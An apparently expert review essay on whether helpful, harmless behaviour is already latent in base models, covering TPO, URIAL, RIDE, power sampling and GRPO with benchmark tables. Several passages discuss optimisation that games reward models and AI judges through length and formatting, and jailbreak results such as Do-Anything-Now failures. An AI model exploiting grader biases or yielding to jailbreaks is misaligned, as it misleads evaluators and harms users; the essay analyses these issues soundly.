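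The institute went further with its next models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then midtrained them on 100 billion more. About 8% of the midtraining tokens were "thinking traces", examples of step-by-step reasoning, many written by models such as GPT-4.1. Another 5% came from Flan and 1.1% from the Tülu 3 SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues say they included instructions and thinking traces "to lay groundwork for post-training".

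The same collection therefore counts as post-training data for the model used for TPO and as pretraining data for Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 base model was trained on a larger version, about 1.45 million documents, because its developers restored examples that the Tülu team had filtered out.

Ettinger and colleagues first tried keeping the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, but the base model put those markers into its output. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answers. The developers then replaced the markers with blank lines. A user might never notice that the finished base model has learned from over a million examples of how a chatbot responds, because it doesn't show a chatbot's usual formatting.

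It's hard to say how much this changes the base model's behaviour. In a test with an earlier version of the midtraining mix, including the instructions and thinking traces raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Those benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and code, so they don't measure how readily the model acts as a helpful or harmless assistant. But the overlap matters for anyone who uses Olmo 3 to study what pretraining provides. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it as one of their pretrained models when they measure how little information a model needs to take on various tasks, including following instructions. If Olmo 3 needs little information to follow instructions, that may be partly because of the Tülu data.

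Something "already in the pretrained weights" may therefore have come from ordinary web text, or a developer may have put it there on purpose near the end of pretraining. TPO's SFT model is based on Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta hasn't published the pretraining data, so outsiders can't check how much assistant text it contains.

### What the experiment can test

TPO is still a good experiment on one stage of training. It did better than DPO on every benchmark when both methods used the same starting weights and reward model. Without any preference training, this particular SFT model could write answers that a reward model scores highly. That supports the view that preference optimisation mostly changes which answers a model gives, out of those it could already write.

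The experiment can't support the same claim about base models. Its results don't show whether what TPO brought out of the SFT weights came from Llama-3.1-70B's pretraining, the 939,344 examples, or both. Distinguishing these sources would take a similar test on a base model, preferably an older one.

### Grading by reward model

The second premise, that the SFT model came to match an aligned model, depends on what each benchmark measures. On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, Li and colleagues mostly graded answers with FsfairX, which they had also used to help choose those answers.

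Suppose the rewards for a model's answers to one request have a standard deviation of one point. The best of 15 answers will then score about 1.7 points above the average, whatever qualities the reward model scores highly. If it gives bullet points higher rewards, answers with bullet points will be selected and the benchmark score will go up, though readers may be no better off.

Li and colleagues also tested a second reward model, from the Tülu 3 project. When it guided the loop and FsfairX only graded the results, scores were higher than when FsfairX did both, at 0.1 against −0.6 on HH-RLHF and −4.1 against −4.8 on BeaverTails. TPO's gains therefore don't depend on quirks that only FsfairX has.

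The two reward models could still favour the same kinds of answers, so they could agree with each other without being right. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a similar open reward model by replacing the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one that outputs a single score, then training it on public collections of preference judgements. One of their two training mixes includes HH-RLHF, so a reward model of this kind may have learned from the same collection that supplies the test requests. Their model picked the better answer in 99.4% of ordinary chat comparisons but only 65.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%.

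XSTest is the only safety benchmark in the experiment that isn't graded by a reward model. It contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that only sound unsafe, and a classifier called WildGuard decides whether the model refused. The SFT model scored 87.8% and Instruct 88.7%, a difference of about four prompts. In Lambert and colleagues' own evaluation, the SFT model was ahead, by 91.1 to 87.1, so TPO had almost no safety gap to close on XSTest. After two rounds of TPO, the SFT model scored 90.4%, or about 12 more prompts right. With 450 prompts, chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two.

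### How AI judges respond to length and formatting

On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another language model judges which of two answers is better. This is much cheaper than asking people, but the judge may favor answers that people wouldn't.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured several of these preferences in four reward models and three AI judges. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, such as length or the use of lists. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models preferred the version with more structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all features, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases.

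Some of these preferences are reasonable, since people like lists too. The reward models' preferences differed from people's about 15% of the time on structure, but more than half the time on jargon and on vague answers that make many broad claims. The AI judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of texts with the same content, one formatted with markdown (headings, bold text and bullet points) and the other in plain prose. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so zero means no bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3-70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human judges chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it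 73% to 97% of the time.

The effect of length varied more. Soumik compared answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that should have been no better. On the same scale, Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favoured the longer answer. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). None of these figures applies directly to GPT-4 Turbo, the older model that is the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

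AI judges may also favour familiar text. *Play Favorites* (2025) lists earlier findings that these judges give higher scores to their own outputs and to text they can easily predict. The SFT model was trained on many answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a GPT-4 judge might give it a small, unearned advantage over Instruct.

TPO changes answers in ways that many of these judges reward. In Li and colleagues' example about finding water in the desert, the rejected answer has 28 words, the chosen one about 250 and the revised one about 425. In the animation example, the revised answer sorts its list under bold headings. The model's critiques praise answers for being "comprehensive" and "detailed", and the answers that follow are longer, though nobody told the model to write at length.

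The effect shows in the gap between AlpacaEval 2's raw and length-controlled win rates. The SFT model's raw rate starts 11 points below its length-controlled one, which suggests that its answers were shorter than the baseline model's. After two rounds of TPO, the raw rate is 7.5 points above the length-controlled one, and in the larger run it is nearly 18 points above. Instruct's two rates are only 2 points apart. As a result, after two rounds the SFT model is 5.6 points ahead of Instruct on the raw rate but 3.9 points behind on the length-controlled one.

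The correction covers only length, so a preference for formatting can still affect the result. Li and colleagues report their Arena-Hard scores as plain win rates, with no correction for length or formatting.

Developers who train against a reward model face the same problem, and some guard against it. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) subtracts a length penalty from the reward model's score during training and tracks the average answer length. Li and colleagues ran TPO without such a penalty. Adding one would be simple and would show how much of the gain remains when longer answers no longer score higher.

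### The best case for a match

TPO raised the SFT model's Arena-Hard score from 44.1 to about 70 with either reward model, which is a very large gain to attribute to formatting. Longer answers can also be better. When Soumik compared complete answers with cut-off versions, each of the five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Some of the detail TPO adds may therefore be what the user wanted.

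MATH-500 provides the cleanest evidence because its answers are either right or wrong. The SFT model alone solved about 309 of the 500 problems. With TPO it solved 356 or 350, depending on the reward model, and Instruct solved 332. The gain over the SFT model alone is unlikely to be chance. The lead over Instruct could be, but matching Instruct doesn't require a lead. This is good evidence that the SFT model can reach better answers than it usually gives. But MATH-500 measures mathematical skill, which has little to do with whether a model is harmless.

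So for helpfulness, the second premise is roughly right when the aligned model is an unaided Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But Instruct isn't a very demanding standard. Lambert and colleagues trained a DPO model from the same SFT weights, using about 354,000 preference examples instead of the roughly 64,000 requests behind Li and colleagues' DPO model. On AlpacaEval 2, Lambert and colleagues' model had a length-controlled score of 49.6, compared with 33.4 for Instruct and 26.3 for the SFT model.

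The two teams used slightly different settings, but their scores for the SFT model are close enough (26.3 and 27.8) for a rough comparison. Thorough preference optimisation added about 23 points, two rounds of TPO added about 5, and the larger TPO run, with 120 answers per request, added 10. If preference optimisation only brought out what a short search could find, its much larger gain on this measure is odd. A better reward model might narrow the difference. So far, TPO has matched a fairly modest amount of preference training.

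### Matching on average and in the worst case

All of these scores are averages. That's usually fine for helpfulness, because a user who occasionally gets a dull answer loses little. An average is less adequate for harmlessness, because people who want harmful output will search for requests that get past the model's refusals and reuse whatever works. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times independently has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

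Lambert and colleagues' safety scores show how an average can hide this. The table compares their 70B model before and after DPO with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Safety benchmark (higher is better) | Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.8 | 97.8 | 80.6 |
| XSTest | 91.1 | 94.9 | 87.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.1 | 99.2 | 81.3 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.3 | 87.0 | 71.0 |
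| Do-Anything-Now | 93.7 | 69.0 | 80.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 88.6 | 86.3 | 59.2 |
| Average | 94.4 | 89.0 | 76.5 |

DPO made the model safer on XSTest but less safe on Do-Anything-Now, which wraps 300 harmful requests in known jailbreak templates. Failures on Do-Anything-Now rose from about 19 to 93. The DPO model does worse than Instruct on this attack, even though its average is much better.

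None of the six benchmarks in the TPO experiment consists of jailbreaks. The BeaverTails score is an average reward over 700 prompts, so one disastrous answer scoring 20 points below the rest would lower it by less than 0.03. Li and colleagues suggest that the smaller spread in rewards across repeated answers after TPO makes an unexpected, harmful answer less likely, but a model that gives the same harmful answer to a jailbreak every time would also have a small spread.

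The loop could even make a successful jailbreak worse. Each round revises the answer with the highest reward, and reward models sometimes misjudge safety. Dong and colleagues' reward model chose the wrong answer in about one in eight safety comparisons. If the reward model ranks an answer that helps with a harmful request above a refusal, TPO will make that answer more detailed over the next two rounds.

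## How far base models get without a reward model

TPO's starting model had already learned from 939,344 example answers, and a reward model chose among its outputs. A stricter test removes both advantages by using a base model helped only by a fixed prompt or a better way of sampling text.

### URIAL, a prompt with three examples

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a fixed 671-word text placed before the user's request. It opens with instructions to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, adapted from a prompt for Meta's Llama-2-chat. Three sample questions with answers follow. In one, someone asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole their money. The sample answer is a sympathetic refusal that suggests talking to a trusted person or reporting the theft. The other two questions are about interrogating a suspect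 lawfully and about renewable energy. Both answers start with a greeting, followed by a numbered list.

The user's question comes last, under the same heading as the samples, so the natural continuation is a fourth answer in the same style.

Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded 800 of the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the other 200 for safety. The style of the examples made a large difference. The base model Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template, 3.18 with plainly written examples, 3.72 with similar questions retrieved for each request from a collection of 800,000, and 4.33 with URIAL's three fixed examples.

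Stronger base models prompted with URIAL scored higher than their official aligned versions. Mistral-7B scored 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had supervised fine-tuning. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74, against 4.67 for Llama-2-70B-chat, which had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Llama-2-70B still scored 4.62 when the prompt kept only the renewable energy example. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning and RLHF may matter less than people had believed when the base model is well pretrained.

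Lin and colleagues' result is better evidence than TPO for the view that the pretrained weights already contain an assistant. They didn't change the weights or use a reward model, and their prompt was the same for every request, so it couldn't supply the content of the answers. The prompt did carry some influence from post-training, because they modelled its sample answers on the way ChatGPT and GPT-4 write, but 671 words can convey little besides a manner of answering.

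The test did not clearly separate good models from very good ones, though. On a five-point scale, Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 0.01 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.06 below the best GPT-4. Some aligned models also had odd faults. Mistral-7B-Instruct's output was wrong about whether Facebook had changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL got this right. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

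### A retest on newer models

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, an established benchmark that had supplied only 8% of Lin and colleagues' instructions. MT-Bench has 80 questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. Each cell in the table gives the base model with URIAL first and its official aligned version second.

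| Base model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
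| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The aligned version has the higher average score in all nine pairs. The gap is small only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two models on which Lin and colleagues had based their claim. With Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-Base, URIAL scores more than two points below the aligned version.

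At 70B, the gap opened between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The first-turn score with URIAL barely moved, from 7.61 to 7.71, while the aligned version's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Meta's post-training may have improved, or Llama 3 may have learned more in pretraining that URIAL can't bring out, but we can't tell which from these scores. Either way, URIAL's original success evidently owed a lot to the modest quality of the aligned models available in 2023.

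Much of the remaining gap comes from follow-up questions. GPT-4-Base drops by almost three points on the second turn, while the aligned GPT-4 doesn't drop at all. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was because each of URIAL's sample conversations ends after one answer. They had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to every sample, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. A prompt that kept URIAL's original samples and added three two-turn examples, labelled as a separate group, scored 6.71, about a point below the aligned version. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the best such prompt raised the score from 5.55 to 6.31, while the aligned version scored 7.21. Sample dialogues had similarly helped LIMA. The poor second turns were therefore partly due to the prompt, but most of the newer base models are a point or more behind even on first turns.

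### What the examples contribute

Measuring what URIAL adds requires the base model's score without it, which was surprisingly high. Lin and colleagues had always chosen the most probable next token (a temperature of zero) and lowered the probability of tokens already in the text (a repetition penalty). When Zhao and colleagues used these settings without any examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns. URIAL's three examples raised the score to 7.00, only about a quarter of the way to the aligned version's score of about 8.06.

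Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be sampled. They made the bare base model much worse but hardly affected the aligned model. Zhao and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reshapes the probabilities so that even fairly random sampling gives a good answer. If so, the base model's most probable continuation was often already a decent answer, but a few improbable tokens could lead the model away from it.

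They also took the examples apart to see which elements helped. These are first-turn scores:

| Contents of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Each answer moved to another question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers to questions of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
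| Random answers to questions of other types | 4.13 | 3.73 |

The answers alone give nearly the full benefit, so the base model mainly needed examples of what a good answer looks like. That fits the superficial alignment hypothesis.

However, moving each answer to a different question in a six-example prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13, where the lowest possible score is 1. Presumably the model continued the pattern in the prompt, in which answers were unrelated to the questions. A base model under URIAL is helpful because it is continuing a document of helpful answers, so a bad document can make it unhelpful.

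Zhao and colleagues tried up to 250 good examples, but first-turn scores levelled off after 10 to 30. Choosing examples carefully worked better. They tested 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the one that raised the MT-Bench score most, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6.95 to 7.81, not far from the aligned version's 8.27. But they chose the examples using the same questions on which they reported these scores. On AlpacaEval 2, which they didn't use in the search, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 7.28% to 8.19%.

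The same examples can also be used as training data, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared directly. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better on first turns with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two were about equal up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning did better. These results suggest that a base model needs very little information to answer a single question well.

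On follow-up questions, however, fine-tuning improved scores even though every training example had only one turn, while adding the same examples to the prompt lowered them. Zhao and colleagues think the prompted model overfits to the style of the examples. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model something more general about how to reply, which is hard to explain if both methods merely selected an assistant already present in the base model.

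### RIDE, a better prompt for an easy comparison

URIAL uses examples written by hand. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) automates the process. It adds candidate examples to a base model's prompt one at a time and measures how much each changes a judge's scores on 50 test instructions. GPT-4o then rewrites the best candidates in several styles, and a search finds the best sets of three.

Informative examples raised the average score by 0.18 points in their original form and by 1.02 points after GPT-4o rewrote them to be longer, warmer and more clearly structured. For safety, the best style was to decline and then offer something useful. Replacing one of three informative examples with such a refusal raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 2.81 to 4.45 out of 5.

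On MT-Bench, the best RIDE prompt scored 6.74 with Mistral-7B-v0.1, compared with 6.46 for URIAL. It also beat URIAL with Llama-2-7B (4.93 to 4.70) and with OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (3.85 to 3.53). The lower scores with these two models show that a prompt of this kind can't make up for a weak base model.

Hua and colleagues also report that a base model with RIDE can outperform its aligned version. In their tests, Mistral-7B-v0.1 with RIDE beat Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on all three benchmarks. But this was already one of the easiest pairs for a base model. Lin and colleagues found that URIAL put the base model ahead, and Zhao and colleagues found it only 0.18 points behind. RIDE improved on URIAL by 0.28 points on MT-Bench, a small gain but enough to put the base model ahead. Hua and colleagues didn't test Llama 3 or GPT-4-Base, where the gap is more than two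 points.

RIDE also relies partly on outside preferences. GPT-4o judged the answers and rewrote the examples, so its preferences helped shape the prompt. It acted much like a reward model, but only once, in advance, rather than for each request.

### Power sampling

The temperature result suggests that a better search for a base model's probable answers might replace some training, if those answers are better than the ones it usually writes. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) develops this idea for mathematics, code and science.

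They hoped to replace reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, and they compared their method with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the usual algorithm. In GRPO, a model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training makes the solutions that do better than the group's average more probable. Some researchers think this only sharpens the base model, meaning that it concentrates probability on solutions the model was already likely to write. If so, sharpening the probabilities directly should work about as well.

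Karan and Du sharpen with the power distribution. If *p(x)* is the probability that the base model gives to a complete answer *x*, the new probability is

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z

where α is greater than 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. They used α = 4. An answer that was twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as probable.

This sounds like lowering the temperature, but low temperature applies the exponent to each next token separately. Karan and Du show the difference with texts of two tokens, each of which is either *a* or *b*. The text *ab* has a weight of 0.40, *ba* and *bb* have 0.25 each, and *aa* never occurs. With α = 2, the weights for the first token are:

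- Power distribution: 0.40² = 0.16 for *a*, and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for *b*.
- Low temperature: 0.40² = 0.16 for *a*, and (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25 for *b*.

The power distribution gives *a* 56% of the time, and low temperature gives it only 39% of the time. Low temperature adds up the probabilities of the continuations before squaring, which favors *b* because it has two mediocre continuations. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text before adding, so the one good continuation of *a* counts for more.

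*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to reasoning. An imaginary model is asked for 2 + 2. It works the sum out 40% of the time and is then right 95% of the time. Otherwise it guesses and is right 55% of the time. Ordinary sampling is right 71% of the time overall. With α = 4, low temperature mostly makes the model guess more often and raises accuracy only to about 74%, while the power distribution raises it to 86%.

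However, the outcome depends on how the mistakes are spread. If the guess always produced the same wrong answer, that one text would have a probability of 60%, and sampling from the power distribution would produce it 86% of the time. Sharpening improves answers only if the model tends to give correct answers more probability than wrong ones.

Nobody can calculate Z, since that would require the probability of every possible text. Karan and Du avoid the problem with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only relative probabilities are available:

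1. Extend the answer by 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the answer so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the new version x′ with the old version x, and keep the new one with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1 until the answer is complete.

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability that rewriting x produces x′. Including it corrects for some versions being more likely to come up than others. Z cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. With enough repetitions, the samples follow the power distribution. On MATH-500, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

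### The comparison with GRPO

Karan and Du tested three models on MATH-500, HumanEval (164 programming tasks), GPQA Diamond (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions) and AlpacaEval 2. All scores are percentages.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
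| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
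| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On mathematics, power sampling brings the two Qwen models within four points of GRPO without training, an answer checker or a reward model. But sampling at low temperature, which requires no extra compute, provides 77% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The wins on code are less impressive than they look. The GRPO models trained only on mathematics problems, so HumanEval measures how well that training carries over to programming. The largest margin, 73.2 against 13.4, comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which Karan and Du list as a base model even though it had already been trained to follow instructions. GRPO made this model worse at programming, so part of the margin comes from that decline.

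Earlier training may also have helped the Qwen models, since Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining of the previous generation, and the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 had extra training in mathematics. The two Qwen models' baseline scores, from ordinary sampling, are identical on both HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

AlpacaEval 2 is the only one of the four benchmarks that measures general helpfulness, and the two base models win less than 9% of its comparisons even with power sampling. This method makes a base model much better at finding the answer to a problem, but still leaves it a weak general assistant.

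### Does the sampler reach its target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that power sampling works for a different reason than its inventors gave. The theory guarantees samples from the power distribution only in the long run, and practical runs are far too short for that guarantee to apply.

The rule in step 3 is supposed to accept a slightly less probable version fairly often, so that the sampler can explore. But rewriting a long passage can change its log probability by tens of units, and a difference of 20 makes one version almost 500 million times as probable as the other. With differences that large, the rule nearly always keeps the more probable version, whatever the value of α. Talwar and colleagues ran 400 steps and found that, as α grew, the sampler behaved increasingly like a simple climb towards higher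 probability and then got stuck.

A similar problem appeared in Power-SMC, a later method that writes many answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. In a run with 64 answers, about eight carried nearly all the weight after 64 tokens. By the end, all the answers traced back to six different beginnings.

If these samplers are really just searching for probable text, a simpler search should do as well. Talwar and colleagues tried Best-of-N without a reward model, so that the base model's own probabilities chose the winner. Each run wrote 16 answers at low temperature and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. In a variant, the search stopped every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable beginnings and copied them. Qwen2.5-7B got these scores on MATH-500:

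| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 |
| Best-of-16 by average log-probability | 67.2 |
| Best-of-16 with copying every 64 tokens | 70.0 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 |

Plain Best-of-16 recovers 89% of Power-SMC's total gain and the variant recovers 98%, but most of that comes from low temperature. Plain Best-of-16 recovers only about half of the 7.5 points that Power-SMC adds beyond low temperature, while the variant recovers 6.9. Talwar and colleagues examined how Karan and Du's original sampler behaves but didn't include it in this comparison, so the evidence against it is less direct.

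Ji and colleagues got a worse result from Best-of-N. With 32 answers from the same model, it scored 65.0%, compared with 70.6% for Karan and Du's sampler and 70.8% for their own faster version. The scoring rule might explain some of this. Ji and colleagues selected answers by the model's log-likelihood, and if they used the total for the whole answer, short answers had an advantage because each extra token lowers the total. In Talwar and colleagues' test, selecting by the total scored 62.6%, slightly worse than low temperature alone.

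The same bias toward short texts affects the power distribution itself. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token answer has a probability of about 0.005 and a 500-token answer about 10⁻²³. Raising both to the fourth power widens the gap. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution instead of sampling from it, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers too short to be useful. The instruct version, which already gave answers of a suitable length, improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH-500.

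So for the base model, practical samplers seem to work partly because they never reach their stated target. This critique weakens the theory more than the scores. A 7B base model can easily produce much better solutions than it normally gives, and its own probabilities are a good enough guide to find many of them among 16 attempts. This search is small and uses no outside information about the right answer, so "latent in the base model" is a fair description for mathematics at this level.

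### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen a base model?

Karan and Du's result is often taken as support for the sharpening view, which other evidence also supports. They found that most of the GRPO-trained model's solutions were among the texts to which the base model already assigned the highest probabilities. They also cite studies that count a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct. By this measure, the trained model does better than the base model when *k* is small but worse when *k* is large. Training seems to make the model more reliable and less varied. Ji and colleagues found the same loss of variety. When they drew eight answers to each of 100 problems, 83.3% were duplicates after GRPO, compared with 62.5% for their sampler.

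Even the quality of the reward may matter less than expected. Talwar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models improved at mathematical reasoning although the reward had little to do with correctness, and one in which training on a single problem produced most of the usual gain. A single problem seems unlikely to teach a model much mathematics, but it might teach the model to use what it already knows.

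There is also an exact mathematical link. With a KL penalty, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r(x)/β), the formula that DPO uses. Talwar and colleagues set the reward to

r(x) = β(α − 1) log p(x)

and the result is p(x)^α, the power distribution. Sharpening is therefore what reinforcement learning would do if the only reward were the model's own confidence.

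An answer checker gives a different reward, which tests the sharpening view. If the base model assigns the highest probability to a wrong solution, sharpening makes that solution more common, while training with a checker makes it rarer. The improvement that sharpening can't reproduce therefore roughly indicates how much the model learned from the checker. On MATH-500, GRPO leads Karan and Du's sampler by 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 3.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model from another company, Ji and colleagues report that GRPO leads that sampler by 6.8 points and their own by 2.8. GRPO is ahead in all of these comparisons, but by small margins.

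Majority voting sometimes closes the gap. Ji and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 16 solutions and took the most common final answer, which was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for GRPO. With the other two base models, voting scored seven and three points lower than GRPO. Voting also requires answers that can be counted, so it wouldn't help with a request for advice.

Results from many attempts also need careful interpretation. If the answer to a problem is a small whole number, a model with enough tries will sometimes get it right by luck after faulty reasoning. These lucky answers would exaggerate the base model's coverage, the probability that it already gives to good solutions. A user who receives 100 solutions, one of them correct, also still has to identify the correct one.

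Sharpening and learning may also be harder to separate than the debate assumes. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a base model is almost certain of most tokens in a solution and uncertain at only a few points. On HumanEval, 56.7% of the 192-token blocks contained no real uncertainty. The paper's sampler, which rewrites only around the uncertain points, scored 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original method. If a few choices decide whether a solution succeeds, training could improve a model a great deal by changing very little of what it writes. The full title of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with "a few decisions the base model would not make", though the paper still describes it as an open question whether such training creates new abilities.

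Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with about seven billion parameters and from fairly light training on school and competition mathematics, so it can't settle Lambert's doubt about the much heavier reinforcement learning used to train leading models.

This is also weak evidence about harmlessness. The four benchmarks in Karan and Du's study include no harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues left safety out of their retest. Ji and colleagues warn that sharpening could strengthen a base model's hazardous knowledge and biases as readily as its mathematical ability, because no reward model or human feedback steers the result. They recommend using their method on models that have already had safety filtering or instruction tuning.

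## What the reward model contributes

Crediting pretraining for TPO's results also assumes that the test-time steps add little from outside the model. But TPO uses a reward model to score every answer, so some of that credit may belong to the reward model. URIAL and power sampling use no reward model, and base models that rely on them still fall well short of current assistants.

### Why the mathematics predicts a match

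The formula for the ideal result of RLHF, which DPO also uses, takes only a few lines to derive. For one request, let p(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training maximises the average, over answers drawn from π, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / p(y))

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by an exponential of the reward:

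q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of r(y), the terms in p(y) cancel, and the quantity to maximise becomes

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from q)

Z is the same for every π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise. So the best π is q, which researchers call the tilted distribution.

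*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats p as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and q as the updated belief. On this view, alignment involves two separate tasks, choosing q and producing answers that follow it. RLHF does the second by changing the weights, while a test-time method leaves the weights alone and filters or reweights what the model writes.

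Suppose a model has three possible answers to a request, and β is 0.5:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier e^(r/β) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Decent | 0.09 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 3 | 403 | 4.03 | 0.72 |

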